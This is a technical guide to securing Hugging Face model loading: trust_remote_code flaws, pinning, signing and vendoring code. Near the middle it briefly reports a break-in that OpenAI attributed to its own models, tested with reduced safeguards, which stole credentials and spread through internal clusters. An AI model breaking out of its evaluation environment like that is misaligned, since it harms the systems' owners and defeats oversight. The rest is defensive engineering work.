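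When the hardcoded lines were discovered, version 0.11.1 had already fixed the loading of configurations and version 0.14.0 had fixed startup. But the two model files reached the Transformers loader by another route, so an operator who had installed both updates promptly was still exposed. Nemotron models were involved in both the first flaw and the third. vLLM corrected a Nemotron configuration class in version 0.11.1, but a model file for the same family kept its hardcoded `True` until version 0.18.0.

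This happens because vLLM has separate files for many architectures, any of them can call Transformers, and each call has to pass on the operator's choice. One call that omits or replaces that choice is enough to break the ban. The Diffusers remedy, a check at the final import, wouldn't have stopped the third flaw either, because vLLM would have passed that check a value indicating that the user had agreed. A single setting for the whole process, which no model file could change, would be safer. An easier measure is to run a lint rule for the literal `trust_remote_code=True` over the engine's source as well as the company's own. It would have found both hardcoded lines, but not the first two vLLM flaws, where the code never mentioned the flag.

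LMDeploy, by contrast, didn't offer operators a choice. GCVE's *GHSA-9XQ9-36W5-Q796* (2026) lists the calls where the flag was hardcoded. One is in the function that identifies a model's architecture, which every loading route uses, and others are in the tools for compressing models. The person who reported the flaw guesses that the developers hardcoded the flag because their own InternLM models needed custom code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-46432* (2026) covers an overlapping set of calls, and version 0.13.0 fixed these too.

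The scores are a poor guide to which of these flaws matters most. LMDeploy's reporter argued for 5.5 because users choose the model themselves, but GitLab lists 7.8, which the standard formula gives for the same inputs. vLLM's third flaw scores 8.8, although it affects only two architectures and LMDeploy's affected every model with custom code. vLLM's score is higher because its attack is treated as coming over the network and LMDeploy's as local, even though both begin with somebody loading a bad repository.

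### A file written before consent

CVE-2026-80047 is much milder than the others. Transformers downloaded the custom generation file, `custom_generate/generate.py`, and saved it in the module cache on the user's disk before checking the trust flag. If the user refused, the code didn't run, but the file stayed in the cache.

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, published a note about this, VU#456290, on September 1, 2026. The first version, *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026), lists Transformers 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 as affected, with no fix available. On September 24, CERT/CC revised the range to 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 and gave 5.17.0, released on September 9, as the fix. In a statement attached to the revision, Hugging Face explained that the function didn't exist before version 4.52 and that versions up to 4.56.2 checked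 the flag first. Anyone still using the original note would wrongly treat versions 4.49.0 to 4.56.2 as affected, and versions after 5.8.1, up to 5.16.1, as safe.

In versions 4.57.0 to 4.57.6, an ordinary `from_pretrained` call on a repository with such a file saved the file. From 5.0.0 on, the user also had to ask for custom generation explicitly.

Python code saved to disk does nothing until a program imports it. CERT/CC warns that a later, trusted load might pick up the attacker's file from the cache. Hugging Face disputes this for models on the hub, because the path to each cached file includes the repository's 40-character commit hash, so each version of each repository has its own path. Hugging Face's argument seems right. Only a load of the same repository at the same commit would find the file, and a user who permits that load would download identical code anyway. Hugging Face asked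 for a demonstration that it was wrong, and the revised note doesn't contain one.

This also mostly settles which severity score fits the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated it 7.8, which assumes a complete loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability and would be appropriate if the flaw ran code. Hugging Face's own rating of 4.3 fits an unwanted file much better. The flaw does make a ban harder to enforce. On these versions, a Python file in the module cache doesn't prove that somebody turned the flag on, because it may also be there after a user was asked and refused. Deleting the module cache removes such files without affecting the large weight files, which are in a separate folder.

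### Minimum library versions

A written ban on the flag should therefore include a list of minimum versions. The table lists the ten flaws in order of publication and gives the wider range where databases disagree.

| Flaw | Software and affected versions | Score | Fixed in | Published | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-66448 | vLLM before 0.11.1 | 7.1 or 8.8 | 0.11.1 | December 2, 2025 | GitLab |
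| CVE-2026-22807 | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.13.0 | 8.8 | 0.14.0 | January 21, 2026 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-27893, also CVE-2026-4944 | vLLM 0.10.1 to 0.17.1 | 8.8 | 0.18.0 | March 27, 2026 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 8.8 | 0.38.0 | May 7, 2026 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 8.8 | 0.38.0 | May 14, 2026 | Zaban and Shani |
| CVE-2026-46517, also CVE-2026-46432 | LMDeploy up to 0.12.3 | 7.8 | 0.13.0 | May 21, 2026 | GitLab |
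| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers before 5.3.0 | 7.8 | 5.3.0 | May 24, 2026 | Pluto Security |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers before 5.5.0 | 8.0 or 7.7 | 5.5.0 | June 3, 2026 | GitLab |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers before 0.38.0 | 7.5 | 0.38.0 | July 13, 2026 | OSV |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 4.3 or 7.8 | 5.17.0 | September 1, 2026 | CERT/CC |

For these flaws, the rule comes down to four lines:

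```
diffusers>=0.38.0
lmdeploy>=0.13.0
transformers>=5.17.0
vllm>=0.18.0
```

Python's package installer, pip, accepts such a list as a constraints file, which limits the versions of these packages without installing any that a project doesn't need. The file affects only installs that use it, so the build check on finished containers should compare the installed versions with the same list. A team that can't move to 5.17.0 yet could accept 5.5.0 for a while, since the only flaw the table still lists for that version saves a file without running it.

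Upgrading is harder for teams still on Transformers 4, because a new major version can break their own code. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2289* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable to the kernel flaw, while Pluto Security found that the dangerous route first appeared in 4.56.0. Both sources therefore treat 4.56.0 and later 4.x versions as vulnerable. Removing the `kernels` add-on closes that route until the team can upgrade, but it slows attention in models that used it.

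Version numbers can also be misleading when the library is part of another product, because the vendor may fix an older version without changing the library's version number. For the third vLLM flaw, NVD lists Red Hat's AI Inference Server and Enterprise Linux AI among the affected products and identifies the fixed builds by Red Hat's build numbers. For these products, the company has to use Red Hat's list of fixed builds.

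The rule also has to specify how quickly people must upgrade, and waiting for a CVE number is too slow. Transformers 5.3.0 was available for 81 days before CVE-2026-4372 became public. Until then, the only public hint was a line in the release notes about "a security vulnerability" among ordinary kernel repairs. The Diffusers race took a similar time to reach the official database. Zaban and Shani date its publication to May 20, but NVD's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) gives July 15, eleven weeks after the fix. Pluto Security found that fixed versions of Transformers took 32 days to overtake vulnerable ones in weekly downloads, and that vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of downloads nearly three months after the fix. Upgrading these four libraries monthly, with or without an advisory, would have shortened most of that exposure.

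Upgrading takes some engineering time, since a new version can change a model's speed or output and somebody has to test for that. It is still much less work than reviewing modeling code, because one upgrade covers every model the company runs.

### Removing the code before users get the model

Upgrades fix only known flaws, so a company can also remove any code that an undiscovered flaw might allow to run. An intake job fetches each model once, strips out the code and puts the result in an internal store, which staff use instead of downloading from the hub.

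The job should copy only the kinds of file that a natively supported model needs, such as safetensors weights, JSON settings and tokenizer data. This is safer than copying everything and deleting the files that end in `.py`, for the same reason that Pluto Security prefers a list of permitted configuration fields. The job then has to deal with the settings:

- Remove `auto_map` from every JSON file, at every level. In the first vLLM flaw, the entry was inside the section for the model's vision component, where a search of the top level would miss it.
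- Reject any configuration that contains `trust_remote_code`. A repository has no legitimate need to answer that question for the user.
- Reject `_attn_implementation_internal`, and hold back other unfamiliar fields that begin with an underscore. Rejecting all such fields would be too strict, because every Diffusers model has an ordinary one called `_class_name`.
- For Diffusers, reject a `_class_name` that is a list instead of a single name, because the list form points to a Python file. Component entries need the same scrutiny.

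If a model had been cleaned of Python files and `auto_map` entries, vLLM and LMDeploy would have had no custom code to run, even with the flag hardcoded on. Cleaning would also have removed `None.py`, LightGlue's self-granted permission, and the field that led to the kernel download. The Diffusers race can't happen with the internal store because its files don't change between two requests.

Cleaning doesn't help when the user's own call names a second repository on the hub, as in two of the Vancir variants. In that case, the machines that load models need a network rule that allows access to the internal store but not the public hub. Red Hat recommends a similar restriction for its vLLM customers, and SentinelOne suggests allowing connections only to approved registries. The rule also blocks a developer who tries to load a model from the public hub instead of the internal store.

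Cleaning suits only models with native support. A model that needs its custom Python code will fail to load after cleaning, as a ban is meant to ensure, and it can be used again only if someone vendors the code and rewrites the configuration to match. Cleaning can also break a model by accident, so the intake job should end by loading the model with the flag off and comparing a few outputs with known good ones.

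### Testing the ban with a harmless repository

The company can also test whether turning the flag off blocks custom code on its own systems. It can set up a private repository with a tiny model and a custom Python file that does something harmless, such as creating an empty file with a recognizable name in a temporary folder. If that file appears after someone loads the model with the flag off, the custom code ran despite the ban.

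The test should begin with the flag on, on an isolated machine, to confirm that the marker appears. Otherwise, a missing marker later could just mean that the test repository is broken. The team then loads the model with the flag off by every route that staff use: Transformers in a notebook, the inference engine's start command, the compression tools and the evaluation scripts. Each route is worth trying with the model on the hub and again from a local folder, since Diffusers treated the two differently. The repository can include a tokenizer file, a custom generation file and an `auto_map` entry that names a second test repository, each with its own marker. For the generation file, the tester should also check the module cache, because if the file is there but its marker never appeared, the library saved the code without running it.

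Such a test would have caught the LMDeploy flaw and vLLM's startup flaw, which affected models generally. It would also have caught one of the Diffusers variants if it included a custom component in a local folder. It would have missed flaws that depend on a particular architecture, such as LightGlue or Kimi K2.5, and would have had almost no chance of hitting a gap of 0.3 seconds. A failed test therefore proves that a ban is broken, but a pass is weaker evidence that the ban works.

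The test takes little effort to repeat, and the best time is after every upgrade of a library or engine. vLLM's hardcoded lines were in files for individual models, and engines add such files all the time. A team that relies heavily on one architecture could build a version of the test for that architecture.

### Whether the flag is still worth anything

These ten flaws could suggest that the flag is worthless, and Pluto Security comes close to saying so when it advises treating any function that loads a model as one that can run code, whatever its safety settings. It also points to a similar failure outside Hugging Face's libraries. PyTorch's `weights_only` setting is supposed to make it safe to open untrusted weight files, but in April 2025 a flaw with a severity score of 9.8 (CVE-2025-32434) let a crafted file run code with the setting on. The good reputation of both settings arguably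 made matters worse, because a team that believes a setting makes loading safe has less reason to keep passwords and cloud credentials off the machine.

Zaban and Shani describe a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face in which a malicious dataset used two ways of running code in the company's data-processing pipeline. The intruder then collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no sign of changes to public models. The break-in didn't involve the trust flag, but it showed that files people treat as data can lead to a serious compromise, and that an AI system can find the way in.

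Leaving the flag off in a current library still stops the ordinary attack, which needs no flaw in the library: someone puts hostile Python in a repository and waits for somebody to run it. The LMDeploy reporter argues that the flag protects people who follow a tutorial and type the wrong repository name, while those who know what they are loading can still opt in. To get past the flag now, an attacker needs a new flaw or a victim with an old version, and the fixes in Diffusers and in the kernel loader have made some kinds of new flaw less likely.

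There is little evidence on how often attackers have used these flaws. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) had no record of anyone exploiting the Diffusers race as of November 27, 2026, and estimated a 0.3% chance of exploitation within 30 days. But the race is the hardest of the ten flaws to use, and silent code execution is hard to notice afterwards, so these findings are only weakly reassuring about the other nine.

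The reply is the stronger argument, as long as nobody treats the flag as a substitute for isolation. Models with native support work with the flag off, and turning it off stops the simplest attack. Any machine that loads unfamiliar models should have no production credentials and only the network access it needs, even if the flag has always been off.

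## Pinning code together with weights

An organization may turn on the trust flag to use a model that lacks native support. Even after a reviewer approves the repository's Python, an unpinned load can run code that nobody at the company has read, because the loader fetches the newest version. Pinning restricts later loads to the approved commit, and Hugging Face recommends it for custom models.

### What a commit hash fixes

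Hugging Face repositories use Git, a version control system. Each time the publisher saves a change, Git records a commit, which is a snapshot of the whole repository, and calculates a 40-character hash from its contents. Changing one letter in one Python file gives a different hash. Weight files are too large for Git, so the repository stores a short pointer to each one, containing that file's hash. A single commit hash therefore identifies the code, settings and weights, provided they are all in the same repository.

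Hugging Face's *Sharing* explains that a user can choose a version by commit hash, tag or branch. Only the hash pins the version, because a branch moves with every new commit and the publisher can move a tag. The example in that guide shortens the hash to seven characters, which is too short for a security rule. Seven hexadecimal characters have $16^7$ possible values, or about 268 million, few enough for a computer to search for a second commit that begins with the same seven. A policy should require the full 40-character hash.

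### `revision` and `code_revision`

Transformers has two arguments for choosing versions. `revision` applies to the repository that the user names in the call. `code_revision` applies to the Python code and is documented as being for code in a different repository. Users can easily overlook `code_revision` because `revision` is enough for a model whose files are all in one repository.

Suppose that repository A, `team-a/river`, contains the weights, and its `config.json` includes this entry:

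```json
"auto_map": {
  "AutoConfig": "team-b/river-code--configuration_river.RiverConfig",
  "AutoModelForCausalLM": "team-b/river-code--modeling_river.RiverModel"
}
```

The Python is in repository B, `team-b/river-code`, and the entry follows the form that Hugging Face shows to model authors.

The function that fetches the code compares the two repository names, as the Hugging Face source shows. If they match and the user has not set `code_revision`, it uses `revision` for the code as well. If they differ, it leaves `code_revision` empty, which means the newest version on B's default branch. The results are:

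| Arguments set to a commit hash | Weights and `config.json` in A | Code, if it is in A | Code, if it is in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Newest | Newest | Newest |
| `revision` only | Fixed | Fixed | **Newest** |
| `code_revision` only | Newest | Fixed | Fixed |
| Both | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

The cell in bold is the dangerous case because the user has followed the usual advice and has good reason to think the model is pinned. Whoever controls B can change what runs on the company's machines without any change to A. Downloading A to a local folder doesn't prevent this, because the configuration in that folder still points to B, and an online load still fetches B's newest code.

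The call that fixes both repositories is:

```python
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "team-a/river",
    revision="FULL_COMMIT_HASH_OF_A",
    code_revision="FULL_COMMIT_HASH_OF_B",
    trust_remote_code=True,
)
```

Pinning code with `code_revision` works only if all the code is in one repository. If `auto_map` took the configuration class from repository A and the model class from repository B, the Hugging Face loader would use the same `code_revision` for both. A commit from one repository doesn't exist in the other, so the load should fail. A failed load is better than running the wrong code, but the company has to gather the files into one folder before it can use the model.

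Other tools don't always make the `code_revision` argument obvious. vLLM's wrapper around the same code loader accepts both `revision` and `code_revision` but pins neither by default. Snowflake's wrapper for Transformers pipelines lists `revision` and `trust_remote_code` by name but not `code_revision`, although it accepts extra arguments. Anyone using such a wrapper should test whether the pin reaches the code loader.

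An easy test is to load the model on an isolated test machine and check that `type(model).__module__` contains the approved commit of B. This works because Python names the module after its path in the module cache, which includes the commit. The test is meant to catch mistakes, not attacks, since hostile code could change the name once it is running.

### The race in Transformers

An unpinned load can also mix two versions of one repository. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers downloads `config.json` and records which commit it came from, but in some flows doesn't pass that commit to the function that fetches the Python code. That function fetches the newest version from the hub instead. If the publisher has added a commit in the meantime, the configuration comes from the old commit and the code from the new one.

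The weights can have the same problem. A reply in *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, a forum thread from March 2026, explains that when Transformers downloads single files, it uses the commit it has recorded mainly to search the local cache. If a file isn't there, Transformers downloads it from the revision the user requested, such as `main`. The `snapshot_download` function, which fetches a whole repository, looks up the commit once and uses it for every file, so it is the better choice for an approval job.

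Transformers does print a warning before it runs the new code. It prints this warning whenever it downloads a code file that wasn't in the cache and no code version is set, so people also see it the first time they load a harmless model. Zaban and Shani describe it as a warning about the mismatch between commits, but the library's source code doesn't include a comparison of the two. The advice in the warning is to pin a revision, which the user in the two-repository example has already done; that user needs to set `code_revision` instead. Setting `revision="main"` for a model whose code is in the same repository as its weights is worse, because it silences the warning without pinning the code to a commit.

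Zaban and Shani describe an author who briefly adds malicious code to a trusted repository, then reverts the change and erases the commit from the history. Anyone who loads the model without a pin while that commit is the newest will get the malicious code, even without the race. With 10,000 loads a day, spread evenly, a bad commit that stays up for one minute reaches about seven of them. If the gap in Transformers is about 0.3 seconds, as in Diffusers, the race adds an average of only 0.035 loads.

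The race is more serious for a company that checks the commit separately. Its loading tool might look up the newest commit, find it on the approved list, and then load `main`. Or it might log the configuration's commit as a record of what ran. In both cases, the code that runs could come from a different commit. The publisher may have since erased that commit, so the module cache on an affected machine could hold the only remaining copy of the code. Investigators should save that copy before anyone clears the cache.

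Hugging Face has acknowledged the flaw, but Zaban and Shani don't name a version that fixes it. The most promising candidate, a change in Transformers 5.22.0 (released on October 29, 2026), probably doesn't close the race. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists it as "Forward code_revision to every pipeline loader", which suggests that it passes on a value the user has set, but the race happens when the user hasn't set one. Nothing else in the notes for 5.22.0 looks like a fix, so it is safest to assume the race is still there.

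The change does seem to fix a different problem, in `pipeline`, the Transformers shortcut that loads a model together with its tokenizer and other parts. The word "every" suggests that some of those parts used to load without the user's `code_revision`. A team that uses `pipeline` with code from a second repository should require version 5.22.0. Naming a full commit hash for each repository avoids the race whether or not Hugging Face has fixed it, because the loader gets the same commit on every request.

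### The other files and versions

Tokenizers and processors usually load through separate calls, and each call needs its own pin. Even separate pins haven't always been enough. Hugging Face's *Fix AutoProcessor.from_pretrained silently dropping hub kwargs*, a 2026 change, repaired a bug that discarded several of the user's arguments, including `revision`. Before the fix, the library could look up a processor's settings in the newest version even if the user had pinned the processor.

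The approval should also cover the custom generation file, `custom_generate/generate.py`. Local copies need particular attention because Transformers used to run the file from a local folder without checking the trust flag. Hugging Face's *Require `trust_remote_code` to run a local-directory `custom_generate`* ended this in June 2026.

Some models load other models, as does LightGlue, the image-matching model whose settings could override the trust flag. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights for an existing base model, are a more common example. If a user loads an adapter from the hub and has the adapter library PEFT installed, Transformers reads the base model's name from the adapter's settings and switches to that repository. It then applies the same `revision` to the base model, but a commit hash from the adapter's repository doesn't exist there. It is safer to load the base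 model first and then attach the adapter, each at a commit from its own repository.

Custom code also imports PyTorch, Transformers and sometimes other libraries from the user's machine, so a pinned file can behave differently after one of them is upgraded. Transformers 5.20.0 removed some old methods for handling the model's cache, which would break any custom code that still called them. Version 5.21.1 came out three days after 5.21.0 to repair remote-code loading in vLLM. Modular's *HuggingFaceRepo* documents a workaround for Transformers 5.12, whose remote-code loader fails on some local copies of hub models. An organization can pin all these packages at once with a container image identified by its digest, a hash of the image's contents.

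A pinned environment can still receive monthly security upgrades. The team builds a new image, runs its tests and records the new digest. If the repository's Python hasn't changed, reviewers mainly need to consider the library changes that affect it, which is much less work than rereading the model's code.

### A sample approval record

The company needs one record for all of this, which its loading tool can read as well as its reviewers. For the two-repository example, it could look like this:

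```yaml
model: river
reviewers: [NAME, NAME]
approved: DATE
expires: DATE
allowed_on: isolated inference servers
trust_remote_code: true

weights_and_config:
  repository: team-a/river
  revision: FULL_COMMIT_HASH
code:
  repository: team-b/river-code
  code_revision: FULL_COMMIT_HASH
  files:
    configuration_river.py: SHA256
    modeling_river.py: SHA256
tokenizer:
  repository: team-a/river
  revision: FULL_COMMIT_HASH
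  custom_code: none
processor: none
custom_generation: none
nested_repositories: none

environment:
  container: IMAGE_DIGEST
  python: VERSION
  transformers: 5.22.0
  inference_engine: NAME_AND_VERSION
  dependency_lock_file: SHA256
```

The `none` entries are worth writing out because they show that the reviewer looked for those files. The `files` list should also cover any Python files that the main ones import.

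Staff shouldn't have to copy these hashes into their scripts. A small internal function can take the model's name, read the record and pass the right pin to each loader. It can also block loading if the record has expired or the container's digest differs from the recorded one.

When the publisher releases an update, the reviewer can use the hub's comparison view to see what changed since the approved commit. Reviewing a change to a few lines takes much less time than a first review. Even if only A has changed, the reviewer should check `config.json`, since `auto_map` could now point to different code.

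NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* includes a real command that combines a pin with the trust flag. It converts DeepSeek-V4-Flash from the Hugging Face format to the one that NVIDIA's Megatron training software uses. Without the hardware settings, the relevant part is:

```
convert.sh import \
  --hf-model deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash \
  --hf-revision 60d8d70770c6776ff598c94bb586a859a38244f1 \
  --trust-remote-code
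```

NVIDIA tested the GPU version of this conversion on August 4, 2026, and uses the same commit to convert the model back. For one of its training runs, it also pins the matching version of Megatron. This is good practice, and the full hash lets others repeat the test on the same files. However, the command doesn't pin code separately, so it covers any remote code only if that code is in DeepSeek's own repository. The flag may not be necessary, since Hugging Face lists DeepSeek V4 among the architectures that Transformers supports natively. A company copying the command should first try it without the flag.

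### Bad commits, missing commits and altered caches

A pin can keep a company on malicious or buggy code. If somebody copies the newest hash into a script while an attacker controls the publisher's account, the company will keep running the attacker's version after other users have updated. If the publisher fixes a security bug in the modeling code, the company also won't get the fix until somebody updates the record. The sample record therefore has an expiry date, and someone should watch the publisher's repository for fixes between reviews.

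Pinning also relies on the commit remaining available. If the publisher deletes the repository or removes the commit from its history, a new server with an empty cache can't load the model. According to the release notes for Transformers 5.22.0, Hugging Face had to skip some of its own tests for Moshi, a speech model, because the checkpoint "is gone". Keeping an internal copy of the approved files prevents such an outage.

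An attacker inside the company's systems can alter the code without changing the commit. Any program running under the same account can usually edit the copy in the module cache. The loader doesn't check that copy against the original, and the folder name will still show the approved commit.

The loader uses a SHA-256 hash of the cached code to check whether the file has changed since the last import in the same process. If it has, the loader runs the new version instead of rejecting it. An attacker who alters the cache can therefore get the altered code to run at the next load in a running service, without waiting for a restart.

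When a model's code is in a local folder, Transformers compares the cached copy with the file in the folder and replaces the copy if they differ. This gives some protection against changes to the cache alone, but not against changes to the folder.

A stronger defense is to fill both the download cache and the module cache while building the container, then make them read-only for the account that runs the model. The loader only adds missing files, so a complete module cache shouldn't need write access. The server should also run in offline mode so that it doesn't contact the hub. Hugging Face's *Fix cached_files silently returning stale file on read-only filesystem (EROFS)* describes a case in which Transformers contacted the hub, found a newer commit, failed to save it, and silently returned the old file. That result may have suited the company, but it shouldn't rely on this behavior because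 Hugging Face treated it as a bug and fixed it in August 2026.

### Signing the whole directory

The pin doesn't prove that the files on disk are the ones the reviewer approved, because the code loader checks the commit recorded with a downloaded file but doesn't recalculate that commit from the file's contents. A signature can provide this proof. After the review, an approval job puts the weights, settings, tokenizer and code in one directory, calculates a SHA-256 hash for every file, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Before each load, the server checks the signature with the matching public key, recalculates the hashes, and stops if anything is different.

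The signed list of files has to cover the whole directory, because signing only the weights would let an attacker edit the Python or redirect `auto_map`. The server must also reject files that aren't on the list. Otherwise, an attacker could add a Python file that a library later loads by name, as Diffusers did with `None.py`.

This detects changes in the internal store, on a mirror or on the server's own disk, and it covers code from A and B together. Before signing, the team should edit `auto_map` if necessary so that it refers to the code in the directory rather than to B on the hub. The module cache needs the same protection because Python runs the copy stored there. The cache should be empty before the check or part of the same read-only image.

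The check takes time for large models. According to NVIDIA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights take up about 570 GB when stored as 16-bit numbers. A server that can read and hash 1 GB per second would need about nine and a half minutes to hash them all. A team that starts servers often could verify the files once when building a read-only disk image, then check only the image's identity at each start.

A company's signature shows that its approval job accepted these exact files, and a publisher's signature would show that the publisher released them. The publisher's signature can help if an attacker has stolen the publisher's hub password but not its signing key. Neither signature is evidence that the code is safe. An attacker who gets the company's private key can approve anything, so the company should keep that key on a separate system that developers' laptops and the model servers cannot use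 to sign files.

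## Copying architecture code in house

A pinned and signed model that needs custom code still requires `trust_remote_code=True`, so it can't run where policy bans that flag. Vendoring the code, or copying it in house, avoids this because the company's reviewed copy loads with `trust_remote_code=False`. As with other company code, scanners cover the copy and code owners approve changes to it. The company's engineers can repair the copy when a library upgrade breaks it, but they are also solely responsible for maintaining it.

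### Vendoring and mirroring

Programmers were vendoring ordinary libraries, or copying them into their own projects, long before anyone shared AI models. pip, the Python package installer, contains copies of the libraries it uses because it can't rely on a package installer to fetch them. pip's *Vendoring Policy* requires each copy to be a released version of a public library, unmodified except where vendoring itself requires a change, and to include its license file. A text file lists the versions. If pip's developers change a library, they describe the change in a README and keep the patch as a separate file.

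Most of this also applies to modeling code, but model repositories rarely have numbered releases, so the full commit hash serves as the version identifier.

Mirroring means copying a whole repository to an internal server. A mirror keeps working if the publisher deletes the original, but it contains the same Python and `auto_map` entries, so staff still need the `trust_remote_code` flag to load the model. Vendoring means copying only the code that the model uses. In the Go programming language, the built-in command `go mod vendor` copies the packages needed to build and test a program, but not those packages' own tests. According to notes in Go's source tree, the command follows imports, so it leaves out any package that nothing imports. Model repositories have no such command, but a short script can do the same.

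### Vendoring LLaDA step by step

LLaDA-8B-Instruct is a language model with eight billion parameters from GSAI-ML, a research group at Renmin University of China. Most language models write one token after another. LLaDA starts from masked tokens and fills them in over repeated passes, as NVIDIA's *LLaDA* explains, and its repository supplies its own Python for this. The first step is to download one fixed commit:

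```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download

snapshot_download(
    "GSAI-ML/LLaDA-8B-Instruct",
    revision="FULL_COMMIT_HASH",
    local_dir="llada-original",
)
```

This function saves files and never imports them, so it doesn't need the trust flag.

Next, the team lists every Python file that the model can reach. The entry points are the files named in any `auto_map`, including those in the tokenizer and processor settings, plus the custom generation file if there is one. From there, a script can follow the relative imports, which begin with a dot and refer to neighbouring files. Python's `ast` module parses source code without running it:

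```python
import ast
from pathlib import Path

def local_imports(path):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(path.read_text())):
        if isinstance(node, ast.ImportFrom) and node.level:
            yield from [node.module] if node.module else [a.name for a in node.names]

todo, found = ["configuration_llada", "modeling_llada"], set()
while todo:
    name = todo.pop()
    if name not in found:
        found.add(name)
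        todo += local_imports(Path("llada-original", name + ".py"))
```

This version assumes that all the files are in one folder, and it misses any file whose name the code builds at run time. For LLaDA, it should find only the two files it started with. Other models have far more code. *Kimi K2.7 Code*, a coding model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, includes four Python files totaling 162 kB, or roughly 4,000 lines at 40 characters a line.

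The team then copies the files into an internal package, such as `company_models/llada/`. Reviewers should read them before anyone imports the package, since importing runs them.

LLaDA's imports hardly need rewriting. Its model file begins with `from .configuration_llada import ...`, which still works as long as the configuration file is in the same folder. MMaDA, another AI project, has its own *modeling_llada.py* in a `models` folder with that line unchanged. Imports do need rewriting when the code comes from two repositories or from inside Transformers. Hugging Face warns that relative imports in Transformers code have to become imports from the installed library, so `from ...activations import ACT2FN` becomes `from transformers.activations import ACT2FN`.

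Transformers doesn't know about the new package yet. Registration tells it which classes to use:

```python
# company_models/llada/__init__.py
from transformers import AutoConfig, AutoModel, AutoModelForCausalLM
from .configuration_llada import LLaDAConfig
from .modeling_llada import LLaDAModelLM

def register():
    AutoConfig.register("llada", LLaDAConfig)
    AutoModel.register(LLaDAConfig, LLaDAModelLM)
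    AutoModelForCausalLM.register(LLaDAConfig, LLaDAModelLM)
```

Registration works only if the string `"llada"` matches `model_type` in the configuration class, and the configuration class passed to `AutoModel` is the one that the model class lists as its `config_class`. The `register` methods also accept `exist_ok=True`, which lets a company class replace a native one of the same name. It is better to omit this argument, because registration will then fail with an error if a later version of Transformers adds its own `llada` type, and the team will find out that it may no longer need its copy.

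The weights and settings go into the internal store, with every `auto_map` entry removed. A registered class would take precedence over `auto_map` anyway, but without the entry, a script that forgets to call `register()` can only fail. It can't fall back on the publisher's Python. The load itself is ordinary:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from company_models import llada

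llada.register()
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(
    "/models/llada-clean",
    dtype=torch.float32,
    local_files_only=True,
    trust_remote_code=False,
)
```

Someone should read the messages that appear when the model loads. If Transformers can't find a weight that the model class requires, it sets that weight to random numbers and prints a warning, but the model will still run.

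The copy covers only one of the architectures that use the LLaDA name. inclusionAI's *LLaDA2.2-flash* has the model type `llada2_moe` and its own custom code, so it needs a separate copy and review.

### Comparing the copy with the original

The original code still has to run once with the flag on to produce reference outputs, and it should do so on an isolated machine with no credentials or network access. Both versions run on the same inputs in the same container, and the test compares their logits, the model's raw scores for each possible token. A single forward pass is enough and involves no random sampling.

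```python
import torch
from safetensors.torch import load_file, save_file

def save_logits(model, filename):
    ids = load_file("test_inputs.safetensors")["input_ids"]
    with torch.inference_mode():
        logits = model(input_ids=ids).logits
    save_file({"logits": logits.contiguous()}, filename)

# after running both versions:
old = load_file("original.safetensors")["logits"]
new = load_file("copy.safetensors")["logits"]
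torch.testing.assert_close(new, old, rtol=1e-4, atol=1e-4)
```

The results leave the isolated machine as safetensors files rather than pickle files, because untrusted code on that machine could tamper with a pickle file so that it runs malicious code when opened.

The last line accepts a new value $b$ in place of an old value $a$ if

$$|b - a| \le 10^{-4} + 10^{-4}\,|a|.$$

For a logit of 20, that allows a difference of 0.0021. This tolerance is a reasonable starting point for float32 arithmetic after a patch or a library upgrade. An unmodified copy on the same CPU and in the same container should match exactly. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be a missed file or a wrong setting than rounding.

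Models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that is too coarse for such a tolerance. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart, so a difference of one rounding step would fail the test. Comparing the two versions in float32 first is easier, and takes about 32 GB of memory for LLaDA's weights. The team can then run both in bfloat16 and check that the copy differs from the float32 result by about as much as the original does.

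The inputs should include long texts, batches with padding and, for LLaDA, sentences with different numbers of masked tokens. A perfect match only means that the copy is accurate, so anything malicious in the original will also be in the copy.

### Registering a model with vLLM

vLLM has its own list of architectures, so registering a class with Transformers isn't enough to serve the model efficiently. vLLM can also run some Transformers implementations directly, according to vLLM. But for a custom model, vLLM's *Supported Models* requires an `auto_map` entry, which the cleaned checkpoint no longer has. A plugin fits a vendored model better.

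A plugin is an installed Python package that contains a function for vLLM to call at startup. For the `river` model from the pinning example, it could look like this:

```python
# company_vllm/__init__.py
def register():
    from transformers import AutoConfig
    from vllm import ModelRegistry
    from company_models.river.configuration_river import RiverConfig

    AutoConfig.register("river", RiverConfig)
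    ModelRegistry.register_model(
        "RiverModel", "company_vllm.river:RiverModel"
    )
```

```toml
# pyproject.toml
[project.entry-points."vllm.general_plugins"]
company_models = "company_vllm:register"
```

The first argument to `register_model` is the architecture name in `config.json`. The second is a string rather than the class itself, so vLLM imports the class only when needed. vLLM's *Registering a Model* recommends this form for models whose imports start the GPU software, because importing them right away can crash a worker process.

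The Transformers registration has to be inside the plugin too. In the forum thread *Registering with Transformers Auto Classes for out-of-tree models*, a user had registered the classes in the main application, but vLLM's worker processes never received the registration, so they failed when they read the configuration. vLLM loads plugins in every process, sometimes more than once, so the registration function must be safe to call repeatedly.

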